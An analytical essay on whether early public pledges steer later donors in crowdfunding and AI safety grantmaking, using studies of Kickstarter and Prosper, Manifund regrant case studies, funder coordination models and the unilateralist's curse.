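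The study can't detect when a founder pledges through a friend. Donors can't either, so a disguised pledge might work better than an open one. In AI safety, at least some of the other donors would probably recognize the friend's name and could ask how well she knows the founder.

### When donors hide their names or amounts

If visible pledges attract more pledges, hiding them should reduce giving. In a 2016 study of a large crowdfunding site, Gordon Burtch, Anindya Ghose and Sunil Wattal found that when contributors chose to hide their name or the amount they had given, later visitors were less likely to contribute, and those who did gave less.

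The missing information may have been useful to them, or they may have wondered why someone would hide it. Contributors chose what to hide, so the study is less convincing than an experiment would be. It looked at single gifts with a detail missing, on a site where most gifts were public, so it doesn't show what would happen if a site hid every pledge until the end of a campaign.

The same researchers had found in 2013 that visible gifts can discourage others from giving. They studied a site that raised money for journalists, whose articles anyone could read for free. According to Crosetto and Regner, contributors gave less when they saw others giving more often. This is what free-riders would do, since readers get the article whoever pays for it, whereas lenders on Prosper earn interest only on their own loans.

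AI safety research is more like the articles than the loans. From a visible $20,000 pledge, the next donor can infer that someone thinks well of the project, but also that it may not need her money. The endorsement should matter more when she is unsure about the project's quality and the minimum is still far away. If she already likes the project, its need for money should matter more, especially once it has reached its minimum.

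Who pledges seems to matter, as well as how much they pledge. Crosetto and Regner cite Vismara's study of Crowdcube, another British site for buying shares in start-ups. Early investors there attracted others, especially if the early investors had public profiles. On Seedrs, about half of all pledges came from people who hid their profiles, although the site still showed how much they had pledged.

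### Which donors follow

People with the least information have the most to gain from following others. *How Lending Experience and Borrower Credit Influence Rational Herding Behavior* (2023) examines how novice lenders on PPDai, a Chinese lending site, respond to the choices of prominent, experienced lenders. It treats this herding as a way for novices to make up for what they don't know about borrowers.

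*How does Observational Learning Impact Crowdfunding Outcomes* (Aslan, Bakir and Cavdar, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which two projects compete for the same backers, some of whom judge quality better than others. In the model, backers always benefit from seeing earlier backers' decisions, and they benefit most when the experts decide first. Founders also have more reason to propose good projects, particularly when money is scarce.

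Professional funders seem to respond to earlier success too. The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding* covers research on Dutch scientists by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and van de Rijt. They compared scientists who had narrowly won an early-career grant with scientists who had narrowly missed one, so the two groups' applications were almost equally good. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much funding, partly because those who missed out applied less often. A grant also pays for work that can strengthen the next application, so the difference doesn't measure how much the first decision influenced later funders.

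Early support causes later support, at least among strangers who give small sums online. The effect is large for a project that has raised nothing, where one modest gift can raise the chance of attracting another donor by 30 or 40 percentage points. After that, an extra or larger pledge changes the next person's behaviour by only a few percent, much less than the gap between successful and failed campaigns would suggest. Most of that gap probably comes from differences between the projects and between the founders' networks.

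Like a lead gift, the first pledge to an AI safety project should matter most to newcomers. An experienced regrantor learns little from a stranger's $500 pledge but may learn a lot from a colleague's $50,000 pledge. None of these experiments tested pledges of that size between people who know each other.

A funder could repeat the Kickstarter lottery on new AI safety projects by pledging $100 to half of them at random. If the effect were as large as on Kickstarter, about 80 projects would probably be enough to detect it, and the pledges would cost at most $4,000. If the first pledge raised the chance of another by only 10 percentage points, the funder would need about 760 projects, more than Manifund has funded since it began.

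## How AI safety funders use one another's decisions

None of those experiments involved AI safety funders. But Manifund's regrantors often explain their grants in writing, and some name the people they relied on. In 2023 Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gave $20,000 to Timaeus, a new research group. He mentioned that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had recently funded it too. Kidd's money would pay for about half a research paper, and he encouraged other regrantors to fund another half.

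Kidd's gift was a signalling donation, meaning one made partly to change what other donors do. Other gifts only fill a funding gap. Manifund's newsletter *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, from that summer, reports that Greg Colbourn pledged enough for a $6,000 alignment project to go ahead. His money would have done the same for the project if he had given it anonymously.

Many gifts both fund a project and send a signal to other donors. Kidd gave the $25,000 minimum to PIBBSS, which helps academics from other fields move into AI safety, so that other donors would have time to consider adding more. A donor can work out how much of her gift is signalling by asking how much she would give if nobody else would see it.

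### Manifund's case for public regrants

Manifund started its regranting programme with 14 regrantors and $1.5 million from an anonymous donor. Manifund's case for publishing the regrantors' grants is that experts know things about projects that other funders don't, that a published grant reveals some of this knowledge, and that other funders respond to it.

The claim about expert knowledge is easy to believe in Hubinger's case, because he had mentored Jesse Hoogland at MATS before Hoogland co-founded Timaeus. Manifund's Jesse Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, calls this the sweet spot for regranting. Even a donor who already knows that Hubinger is an expert can't know what he has learned from working with Hoogland.

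Other regrants are based on less knowledge of the project. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, told applicants that he didn't intend to spend more than five minutes on each grant. He was offering small sums for work close to his own, so five minutes may have been enough for him to recognise a good idea. But a later donor shouldn't assume that he investigated the project.

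The people who know a founder best tend to have a conflict of interest, because they have taught, advised or worked with her. Kidd funded an Australian training course and an office in Sydney run by someone whose organisation he advises, unpaid. Both times he disclosed this and said that he knew the local talent better than other funders did. Both statements are relevant to how much weight other funders should give his grants.

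Regrantors who write openly about their grants reveal a fair amount to other funders. Manifund asks them to fill in a form with the main points in favour of a grant, their reservations, how they chose the amount and any conflicts of interest. Kidd admitted that after reading several of Timaeus's posts and watching several talks, he still didn't "entirely grasp the research direction". Other funders could therefore see that he was vouching more for the people than for the theory. In another Manifund entry, Hubinger wrote that someone he trusted had recommended the grant, without naming them. A funder who had heard the same person's praise directly could easily count it twice.

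Funders sometimes have little public information about one another's grants. Leopold Aschenbrenner's $200,000 regrant to the research group Epoch AI paid for a benchmark whose details were confidential. Manifund lists the eight projects that received the most from regrantors in its 2025 cycle and gives a reason for 19 of the 25 contributions to them. For the other six, including one of $30,000, it gives only a name and an amount.

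### What the Timaeus regrants did

The hardest premise to test is that other funders respond, and Manifund's main example is Timaeus. In 2023 Hoogland's team wanted to spend six months testing developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Hubinger, Kidd, Rachel Weinberg of Manifund and the trader Marcus Abramovitch gave $143,200 in total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later gave Timaeus $500,000.

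The regrantors clearly influenced each other, though Manifund has given two accounts of how. In 2023 Manifund reported that Weinberg had considered a dominant assurance contract to encourage other regrantors, but offered a 10% match instead, which Hubinger accepted. In 2026 Manifund wrote that Hubinger funded the project and that Weinberg and Kidd added money because of his endorsement. Both accounts could be true if Weinberg made her offer before Hubinger funded the project but paid after he did.

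Another funder shouldn't have treated the four regrants as four independent opinions, because Kidd cited Hubinger's endorsement and both men knew Hoogland through MATS.

Hoogland thinks the regrants also influenced the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He says other funders could easily see who was backing the work and why, and he is "pretty sure it played a significant role" in securing later money. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have got the other funding anyway, though he says this wasn't guaranteed.

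The original Manifund proposal partly supports Richardson's caution. When Hoogland posted it, Timaeus had no funding but had already applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for a somewhat broader project. The regrants therefore didn't prompt that application, though they may have improved its chances. Only the fund's evaluators know whether the regrants changed their minds.

Hoogland and Richardson could both be right. Suppose Timaeus had a 75% chance of getting the $500,000 without the regrants and a 90% chance with them. The regrants then brought in an extra $75,000 on average, or about 52 cents for each dollar the regrantors gave. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund would have spent that money on other projects. If those were 90% as good as Timaeus, the formula for a matched dollar gives

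1 + 0.52 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.05

The signal would have added only about 5% to the value of the regrants, and the rest would have come from what they funded.

Kidd wrote that Hoogland and his colleague Daniel Murfet needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant, and that the larger funders seemed more reluctant, or at least slower. Hoogland says the regrants let the team start months earlier.

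Timaeus later returned to Manifund with a larger request. Despite the earlier endorsements, it received $80,680 of the $670,000 it requested, according to its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026). The money to keep going came from other sources, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Timaeus has since merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats the original $143,200 like an early investment in a start-up and calculates that it would now be worth 53 times as much, or $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting since 2023. The calculation measures how highly later funders valued the organisation, but not whether the regrants influenced them.

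Manifund also chose its examples after seeing how they turned out. Another example is Neuronpedia, which makes tools for studying how AI models work internally. It received its first $2,500 through Manifund and later got money from four other funders. A fair test of the signal would compare all the projects that received regrants with similar ones that narrowly missed out, as researchers did with the Dutch science grants.

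### The Shallow Review and Apollo Research

A larger funder has explained how it found the 2024 Shallow Review, a summary of current AI safety research. In *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Gavin Leech offered a basic update for $8,000, a more careful one for $13,000, and a version with a polished report for policymakers for $17,000. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, paid for the basic version, and Kidd added $1,000.

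Austin Chen was writing a post about promising Manifund projects at the time, and Manifund published it with the news of Nanda's grant. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy read the post and arranged a $5,000 grant. Putz said the project had raised about $10,000 by then and thanked Chen for bringing it to his attention.

This is good evidence that publicity brought in money, but weaker evidence that the regrant did. Chen was already writing about the project when Nanda funded it. Nanda's approval may have helped persuade Putz, but Putz said the project would have qualified for one of Open Philanthropy's open calls, so Leech might have got the same money by applying directly.

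Other donors gave $12,000, more than twice as much as Open Philanthropy, although Manifund later wrote that the post led Open Philanthropy "to fund the rest". Leech ended up with about $26,000 and had to ask people to stop sending money. He put the surplus towards the 2025 edition. Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund the report for policymakers, and nobody wrote it.

Apollo Research received money from its larger funders first. It said in answer to a question on its Manifund page that it already had about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 in early grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Hubinger, Abramovitch and Tristan Hume of Anthropic then provided nearly all of a further $310,000, which Apollo wanted for three jobs that its other funders hadn't covered.

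The regrantors may have chosen Apollo on their own judgment rather than by following the large funders. Hume had met two of Apollo's founders, Marius Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey, and thought their earlier research had contributed significantly to Anthropic's. Manifund said that many regrantors were independently excited about Apollo before they coordinated their grants.

### Regrants that told other funders little

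Manifund now considers the Apollo regrants less exciting than some of its other regrants because they came after $2 million from larger funders. Chen similarly thinks that a regrant to an established group doesn't signal much, because other funders already know how good the group is. Lenders on Prosper seemed to reason the same way when they learned little from the popularity of a borrower with an excellent credit rating.

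Richardson thought three regrants were a poor fit for the programme. Epoch already had significant funding, and other funders couldn't learn much from the regrant because Epoch's proposal was confidential. SaferAI, a French group that rates how AI companies manage risk, received $100,000 from Adam Gleave. It already had several funders, and Richardson worried that its leaders were too inexperienced to manage such fast growth. Gleave still supports the grant, partly because SaferAI can't take money from Open Philanthropy and so has few other places to seek funding.

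In the third grant, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 of his regranting budget to the center's new online magazine. Richardson thought this was a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting, because donors who admire the center can give to it directly, and those who want Hendrycks to find good projects elsewhere get nothing from the grant. Hendrycks objected to being on the list because the magazine was only a couple of weeks old. He thought an earlier regrant he made, for a test of dangerous knowledge in AI models, would have been a fairer example.

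Hendrycks's grant to his own magazine, like a founder's pledge on Startnext, showed that he believed in the project, which other funders would have assumed anyway. Chen added that none of these grants was necessarily bad, since an established group can sometimes use extra money better than a new one.

### What the grant index shows

By July 2026, Manifund's public index listed 331 regrants totaling $5.1 million to 201 projects. Chen wrote in 2025 that a project rarely attracts several regrantors. In the cycle that began that April, 25 of the 88 projects (28%) attracted several. Those 25 received about $1.3 million of the $2 million that regrantors gave.

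Chen accounts for much of the overlap. He gave to 15 of those 25 projects, usually $5,000 or less, and he sometimes added money when he approved a project for the site. Without his grants, only 16 projects would have had more than one regrantor.

In 17 of the 25 cases, all the regrants came in the same calendar month, and the index gives only the month of each grant, so it doesn't show who gave first. Its listing order isn't a reliable guide either. Chen described his $3,000 for a feature film about AI as an "initial offer", but the index lists it between two grants from Leech. For the other eight projects, the months show who gave first.

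| Project | First regrantors | Regrantors who joined later |
|---|---|---|
| *Making God*, a documentary | Kidd, $5,000 in April 2025 | Abramovitch, $5,000 in May |
| AI Digest, which explains AI to the public | Nanda, Chen and Thomas Larsen, $25,000 in June | Joel Becker, $72,000 from July to December |
| Research on acausal interactions between AI systems | Larsen and Lauren Mangla, $60,000 in June | Kidd, $10,000 in July |
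| Research on AI scams that target older people | Nanda, $5,000 in June and July | Abramovitch, $10,000 in September |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Larsen, $10,000 in June | Mangla, Hobbhahn and Alexandra Bates, $125,000 in December and January |
| TransformerLens, a research tool | Nanda and Kidd, $16,000 in July | Chen, $2,000 in August |
| A TikTok channel on AI safety | Nanda and Chen, $10,000 in August | Kidd, $1,000 in September |
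| Agent Island, a test of how AI agents cooperate | Chen, $2,000 in February 2026 | Kidd, $3,000 in May |

Nanda was among the first regrantors for four of these eight projects and never joined one late. Other regrantors may follow his decisions, or he may decide faster than they do. The pattern could also be chance, because the sample is so small.

The order of the regrants doesn't show that one caused another. A founder who needs money may write to several regrantors in the same week, and the slowest to reply will seem to have followed the others. Some donors also choose their gifts at the end of the year, which may be why three regrantors gave to Lightcone in December and January. Becker, who gave the most to AI Digest, explained that his own work had convinced him that AI systems needed testing in more realistic settings, so he might have given just as much if nobody had given before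 him.

The index also misses private influence. Becker was the only regrantor to fund Lyptus Research, but he wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of it. Before funding the acausal research, Larsen asked several people he trusted about the team, and all were positive. If one of them had also advised Mangla, both regrants would have drawn on the same person's advice without either causing the other.

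Funders' written reasons are better evidence that they influenced one another than the dates of their grants. Kidd's comment on Timaeus shows that he knew about Hubinger's regrant and counted it in the group's favour. But even a regrantor who says that another funder's decision influenced her may not know whether she would have made the grant without it.

### When funders wait for each other

A visible grant can also make other funders less willing to give. Apollo said it had received so much enthusiasm that several funders assumed it was already fully funded, or gave less because they expected others to give more. Kidd thought the Center for AI Safety was great and said he would probably fund it, but he wanted to look first for projects that large funders were less likely to cover.

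Chen remembers a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, with each regrantor hoping another would fund them. Everyone thought both were obviously good, but it wasn't clear whose budget should pay for them.

Suppose two regrantors have $20,000 each and both like a project that needs $20,000. Each also has her own favourite project. A regrantor values the shared project at 100, her own favourite at 80 and the other regrantor's favourite at 40, if each project gets its full $20,000. If both pay for the shared project, they split the cost and give the rest to their favourites. The table shows how much good one regrantor thinks their combined $40,000 does.

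| Her choice | The other pays | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 160 | 140 |
| Wait | 180 | 120 |

Each regrantor would rather pay than see the project go unfunded, but would most like the other to pay. Suppose they can't confer, and each pays with the probability that makes paying and waiting equally attractive to the other. That probability is 50%, so a quarter of the time both wait and the project gets nothing.

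A minimum doesn't help here, because either regrantor could meet it alone. It does help for regrantors to talk to each other, and Manifund settled the Apollo case by coordinating the three regrantors. A rule for sharing costs, like the one at Lightcone Commons, removes most of the reason to wait. Weinberg's 10% match for Timaeus may also have helped by making it slightly more attractive to go first.

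### What a gap in funding means

Donors may see it as a warning when other funders haven't paid for a project. Richardson knew that Epoch had other funding, but not for its confidential benchmark, and he wondered whether Epoch's leaders and earlier funders thought the benchmark was less valuable than Epoch's other work. Nanda had a similar worry about adverse selection, where other funders have already taken the good projects and left the bad ones, when he gave $60,000 to a fellowship for people who blog about AI. He was glad to pay because he thought this hadn't happened and the fellowship had "fallen through the cracks".

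A funding gap is a worse sign about a project if funders have already considered the project and declined it. Suppose half of all small projects are good, and a large fund accepts 80% of the good ones it considers and 20% of the bad ones. If the fund has considered a project and declined it, the chance that the project is good falls from 50% to 20%. If there is only a 30% chance that the fund considered it, the lack of a grant lowers the chance that the project is good only to about 45%.

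A donor should therefore ask the founder where she has applied and what happened, as Kidd has done with several applicants. Some refusals have little to do with a project's quality. When Becker funded ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he said that philanthropists were afraid of the subject, partly for political reasons and partly because they lacked expertise.

Some donors give because the large funders won't. Four regrantors together gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley. Mangla said Lightcone found it harder than others to get money from "the usual suspects", and Larsen said many of the usual sources couldn't fund it. Hobbhahn gave about half of his remaining budget, although he had meant to spend it on individual researchers.

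These gifts fill a gap, and they also show that the regrantors don't treat the large funders' refusals as a judgment of Lightcone's work. But another donor should be careful about counting them as four separate opinions, because Larsen and Mangla both worked at the AI Futures Project, which was collaborating with Lightcone on new projects.

When a large fund turns down a project, the refusal can lead one donor to hold back and another to give more. If the fund thought the work was weak, other donors should take that into account. If it refused because of politics or its own rules, a small donor's money may do an unusual amount of good there. Founders can help by publishing the fund's reason, if they were given one.

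### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its evaluators for separate valuations before it combines them. Each evaluator estimates how much good a project would do with its first dollars and how quickly the value of additional dollars falls. The evaluators discuss the projects and can revise their estimates. The funders decide how much to rely on each evaluator, and software then simulates the evaluators taking turns to give away small amounts. On each turn, the evaluator gives to the project where she thinks the money would do the most good, given what the others have already allocated.

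Suppose two evaluators, Ines and Omar, can each direct $40,000 in blocks of $20,000. The table shows how much good each expects a block to do.

| Block of $20,000 | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Project A, first | 10 | 9 |
| Project A, second | 3 | 2 |
| Project B, first | 6 | 2 |
| Project B, second | 2 | 1 |
| Project C, first | 1 | 7 |
| Project C, second | 0 | 3 |

Ines goes first and funds A. Omar would have done the same, but A now has its first $20,000, so he gives to C instead. Ines then funds B, and Omar gives C a second $20,000. If neither had known the other's choice, both would have funded A, and Omar's first $20,000 would have done less good by his own estimate. If each had left A to the other, A would have received nothing.

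This mostly stops funders from waiting for each other, but an evaluator can still gain by understating how much she likes a popular project. If Ines gave A a low value, Omar would pay for it and she could put all $40,000 into B. Evaluators are less tempted to do this when they discuss their numbers with colleagues they will work with again.

Separate valuations also preserve disagreement. On a Manifund page, a regrantor who has doubts usually doesn't give, and nobody learns why. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, one evaluator's low valuation counts alongside another's high one. But the valuations aren't fully independent, because the evaluators talk to each other and can read the same public pages. If several of them had read Hubinger's comments on Timaeus and raised their valuations, the software would have counted his one opinion several times.

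### A public list of endorsements

Most of what experienced grantmakers think about projects never reaches new donors. Matt Brooks and his colleagues hope to change this with their 2026 database, grantmaking.ai. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public profile for every AI safety project, where experienced reviewers publish and explain their top picks and others can comment or endorse projects. A new donor with $500,000 should be able to find 15 projects that several people she trusts consider excellent and that still need money.

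Founders could also use their profiles to show how long their money will last and where else they have applied. This information might be as useful as the endorsements. A donor could see whether a large fund was still considering a project, had turned it down or had never heard of it, instead of guessing why the fund hadn't supported it. Recipients in the first grant round also had to report any other funding they received while the round was open, according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*.

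The endorsements will be harder to interpret, because reviewers who relied on the same expert would seem to be giving separate opinions.

The first three reviewers were Kidd, Leech and Abramovitch, all Manifund regrantors. Kidd and Abramovitch had funded four of the same projects in the 2025 cycle. They may simply share good judgement, but a donor who sees both names on a project should find out whether they reached their views separately.

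Reviewers could make this easier by writing their reviews before seeing anyone else's. Brooks's team considered hiding each reviewer's scores from the others but decided against it for the first round.

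## Whether early pledges distort funding relative to merit

If donors follow one another, a few badly chosen early pledges could lead them to fund worse projects than they would have chosen alone. This charge against public fundraising depends on four premises:

1. Early pledges cause later ones.
2. Early donors go by something other than merit.
3. Later donors don't correct their mistakes.
4. Better projects miss out on money as a result.

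Evidence from Kickstarter and Seedrs supports the premise that early pledges attract more money, at least from strangers giving small sums. But this does no harm if the project deserves the money, so whether early pledges distort funding relative to merit depends on which projects get them.

### How accurate an early donor has to be

Suppose 50 strong projects and 50 weak ones are raising money. Without early pledges, 50% of the strong projects and 30% of the weak ones reach their minimums. Donors then fund 25 strong projects and 15 weak ones, so 62.5% of the funded projects are strong.

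Now suppose an early donor makes the first pledge to 20 of the projects, and each pledge raises that project's chance of reaching its minimum by 30 percentage points. On average, six more projects reach their minimums. The effect on the quality of funded projects depends on her hit rate, the share of her pledges that go to strong projects.

| | Strong projects funded | Weak projects funded | Share that are strong |
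|---|---|---|---|
| No early pledges | 25 | 15 | 62.5% |
| 20 pledges, hit rate of 50% | 28 | 18 | 60.9% |
| 20 pledges, hit rate of 80% | 29.8 | 16.2 | 64.8% |

If she picks at random, the mix gets slightly worse. If she is right 80% of the time, it gets slightly better. She improves it only if her hit rate is above 62.5%, because that is how well the other donors do without her. In general, her hit rate *h* has to satisfy

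*h* > *s* ÷ (*s* + *w*)

where *s* and *w* are the numbers of strong and weak projects that donors would fund anyway. If the other donors were better judges and funded only 10% of the weak projects, 25 of their 30 projects would be strong, and she would need a hit rate above 83%.

Even random pledges change the share of strong projects by less than two percentage points in this example, which generously assumes that each pledge raises a project's chance of reaching its minimum by 30 points. On Kickstarter, gifts to randomly chosen projects raised their chance of attracting one more donor by about that much, but attracting one donor is far easier than reaching a minimum. If each pledge added only five points, 20 random pledges would lower the share of strong projects from 62.5% to 62.2%.

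### What early donors go by

*Crowdfunding scientific research* (Sauermann, Franzoni and Shafi, 2019) studied 725 campaigns on Experiment.com, an American site where researchers raise money under an all-or-nothing rule. The median target was $3,500, and 48% of campaigns reached their target.

Sauermann and colleagues' interviews with founders and the site's managers suggested that friends and family make up more than half of the average campaign's backers. The researchers add that a campaign is unlikely to succeed without a lot of early support from this group. Early pledges on the site therefore partly reflect how many friends a founder has and how much those friends can afford to give.

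Undergraduates and master's students reached their funding targets 61% of the time, compared with 33% for senior professors, partly because the students asked for less. A grant committee would have expected different campaigns to succeed. The table compares campaigns that were otherwise similar. A figure of 2 means that campaigns with that feature had twice the odds of reaching their target, and "unclear" means that the difference could be chance.

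| What the campaign page included | Odds of reaching the target | Odds of press coverage |
|---|---|---|
| An endorsement | 2.7 | 1.3 (unclear) |
| Progress notes before the deadline | 3.8 | 1.5 (unclear) |
| A video | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| One published paper | 1.6 (unclear) | 3.8 |
| Two published papers | 1.1 (unclear) | 3.7 |
| Three or more published papers | 0.9 (unclear) | 2.4 |
| A general mention of publications, or a link to a list | 0.5 | 1.1 (unclear) |

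Journalists seemed to care about a scientist's published papers, while backers hardly did. Scientists who mentioned their long publication records without naming a relevant paper may even have put backers off.

This doesn't prove that the backers chose badly. No experts rated the projects, so nobody knows whether the successful ones were better or worse than the rest. Published papers show a scientist's past work, and about three quarters of the campaigns didn't mention any. A student's $3,000 pilot study can be a better use of money than a professor's $10,000 project, especially if the professor came to the site because other funders had rejected the idea. Journalists may not be better judges either, since some of their coverage was of a scientist's wider research, which established scientists are more likely to have.

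The strong link between endorsements and funding is more reassuring, because a backer who can't judge a project may do well to rely on a scientist who can. But founders who work hard on a campaign probably collect more endorsements, post more updates and email more people, so the endorsements themselves may not have brought in the money.

Early donors to AI safety projects have often mentored or worked with the founder, so personal connections are a better guide to merit in this field than on a site where a founder's parents may give first. However, an unknown founder with an equally good project still starts at a disadvantage.

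### How well anyone can judge merit

The claim that early pledges distort funding assumes that donors would choose better projects if they judged for themselves. In *Wisdom or Madness?*, Ethan Mollick and Ramana Nanda (2016) compared the decisions of crowds and experts on Kickstarter theatre projects, where they expected the two to disagree a lot. The crowd's decisions mostly matched those of a national panel of experts. When they differed, the crowd had usually funded a project that the experts might have turned down.

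Those extra projects turned out no worse than the ones both groups liked, so the experts seem to have been too strict, and the crowd funded some worthwhile projects that the experts would have turned down. Kickstarter's backers could see how much others had already given, but any copying didn't visibly worsen the results.

Theatre is easier for a crowd to judge than AI safety, because many backers go to plays and can find out afterwards whether a production was any good. The study also can't show how the projects that failed to raise money would have turned out, so the crowd may have passed over some excellent ones.

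For AI safety, the best evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of whether AI models can recognise good safety research proposals. Building it first required measuring how far human researchers agree, so ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by an AI model.

Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were. They then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements, and could change their scores. For two proposals on the same question, the table shows how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same one.

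| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Only researchers who were strongly confident after a discussion clearly exceeded the 50% agreement that coin tosses would produce. Discussion didn't increase agreement overall.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. Among people who had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this more direct comparison covers only 50 of the pairs. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the choices.

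Agreement isn't the same as accuracy. If two researchers are each right with probability *a* and make their mistakes independently, the chance that they agree is

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Agreement of 53% then implies that each researcher is right about 62% of the time. Agreement of 68% implies 80% accuracy, and agreement of 77% implies 87%. An early donor who judged projects as accurately as these researchers did at first would have a hit rate of about 62%, almost exactly the break-even point in the earlier example. If she pledged only when she felt strongly about a project after discussing it, her hit rate would be about 80%.

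These accuracy figures are rough. Agreement of 53% is so close to chance that the researchers' first judgements may have been no better than random guesses. If they shared the same mistaken beliefs, they would agree more often without being more accurate. But some disagreements came from different priorities, such as how much to value novelty, and in those cases neither side was necessarily wrong.

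Unlike the researchers, a real donor can also look into who will do the work, which is often what regrantors know most about. Real projects probably vary more in quality than 135 proposals from one AI model, which should make the worst ones easier to spot. The results still suggest that a pledge from someone only moderately confident, even an expert, contains very little information about a research idea.

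### Whether later donors correct mistakes

Later donors can make even an early donor with poor judgment useful. In the earlier example, a first pledge helped strong and weak projects equally. Suppose instead that it mainly persuades people to read the proposal. It might then add 30 percentage points to a strong project's chance of success but only 10 to a weak one's. If the early donor chose 20 projects at random, donors would fund 28 strong projects and 16 weak ones, and the share of funded projects that were strong would rise from 62.5% to 63.6%. Her pledges would raise that share as long as more than about 36% of the projects she chose were strong.

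A second reader can easily correct some mistakes. Baig and colleagues found that 17% of the disagreements in the researchers' discussions arose because someone had misread the proposal, and another 9% because someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. An all-or-nothing rule gives later donors time to notice such mistakes, since a bad project fails if they don't contribute.

But later donors don't always check. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund writes that a colleague spoke to several donors who had given to projects because they were confident the fund would support those projects and thought they could move faster than the fund. The fund had already rejected some of the projects, and the colleague doubted that others would meet its standard.

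These donors were copying a decision the fund had never made, a mistake they could have avoided by asking the founder or the fund. This is the clearest evidence that AI safety donors sometimes rely on other people's judgement without finding out what it is, although the grantmaker doesn't say how often this happened or how the projects turned out.

Asking doesn't always help, because some of the most important information is private. The fund had rejected applicants after finding credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or harm to colleagues, but it often couldn't publish its reasons without breaking a confidence. The grantmaker also worried that publishing rejections would start cascades, with other funders turning down the same projects because the fund had.

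That worry is reasonable, since the fund made mistakes too. In one case, the grantmaker noticed a few warning signs about an applicant and began to investigate, then learned that another funder had already paid the applicant, apparently without the same checks. As far as the grantmaker could later tell, none of the feared problems occurred. If the other funder had been as cautious, a sound project might have lost its funding or had to wait for it.

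### Which projects miss out

Early pledges can worsen the mix of funded projects without taking money from any good project. In the example with 20 random pledges, donors fund three more weak projects and three more strong ones, which raises the number of strong projects from 25 to 28. If the extra money would otherwise have gone unspent, no strong project has lost funding.

If donors have a fixed sum to give, the six extra projects have to replace others. Suppose they replace six of the original 40 at random. On average, 3.75 of the six replaced projects would have been strong, so random early pledges leave donors with 0.75 fewer strong projects than before. With a hit rate of 80%, donors instead gain about one strong project.

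Early pledges in AI safety can both redirect existing money and attract new money. Regrantors have fixed budgets, so a grant to one project leaves less for another. But a visible pledge may bring in a laboratory employee who hadn't yet decided to give to the field. Early pledges are more likely to cost good projects money when they influence regrantors than when they attract new donors.

A good project can also fail because nobody reads its proposal. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an argument for supporting the Long-Term Future Fund, points out that Manifund does not guarantee that anyone able to fund a project will evaluate it. The fund was competing with Manifund for donations, but the criticism is fair because many Manifund projects have no pledges.

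Early pledges may make this worse by drawing donors to projects that already have support. But most donors wouldn't read every proposal even if the site hid pledges. They might go by the founder's fame or the order of projects on the page, and a good project from an unknown founder would probably do no better.

Nobody seems to have asked independent experts to compare AI safety projects that raised money on public pages with those that didn't, as Mollick and Nanda did for theatre, so the claim that early pledges cause better projects to miss out is plausible but unproven.

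### When one optimist can launch a harmful project

A weak project wastes money, but a harmful one can leave the world worse off than if nobody had funded it, and may also hurt people who refused to support it. For example, in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

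Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this example in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a well-meaning group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, so the group can do harmful things too often.

In their model, each of *N* people estimates a project's true value, *V*, with some random error. If the project is harmful, the chance that at least one of them thinks it is good is

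1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

where *F*(*x*) is the chance that one person's error is below *x*. Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of thinking the harmful project is good. With four people, the chance that at least one of them does is about 50%. With ten, it is 82%.

A minimum protects against this if reaching it takes several donors. Suppose ten donors can each supply one equal share of the money, and each pledges if she thinks the project is good. The table extends the model to this case, comparing a good project worth 1 with a harmful one worth −1. In the last column, once anyone has pledged, each donor who thinks the project is harmful has a 20% chance of pledging anyway.

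| Pledges needed, out of ten | Good project goes ahead | Harmful project goes ahead | Harmful project goes ahead, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 49% | 78% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 20% | 63% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 1.3% | 19% |
| 8 | 80% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 18% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If ten donors judge independently, requiring five pledges stops nearly every harmful project and hardly any good ones. Requiring all ten is too strict, because a single pessimist can then block a good project. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse and compare it to the veto in the United Nations Security Council.

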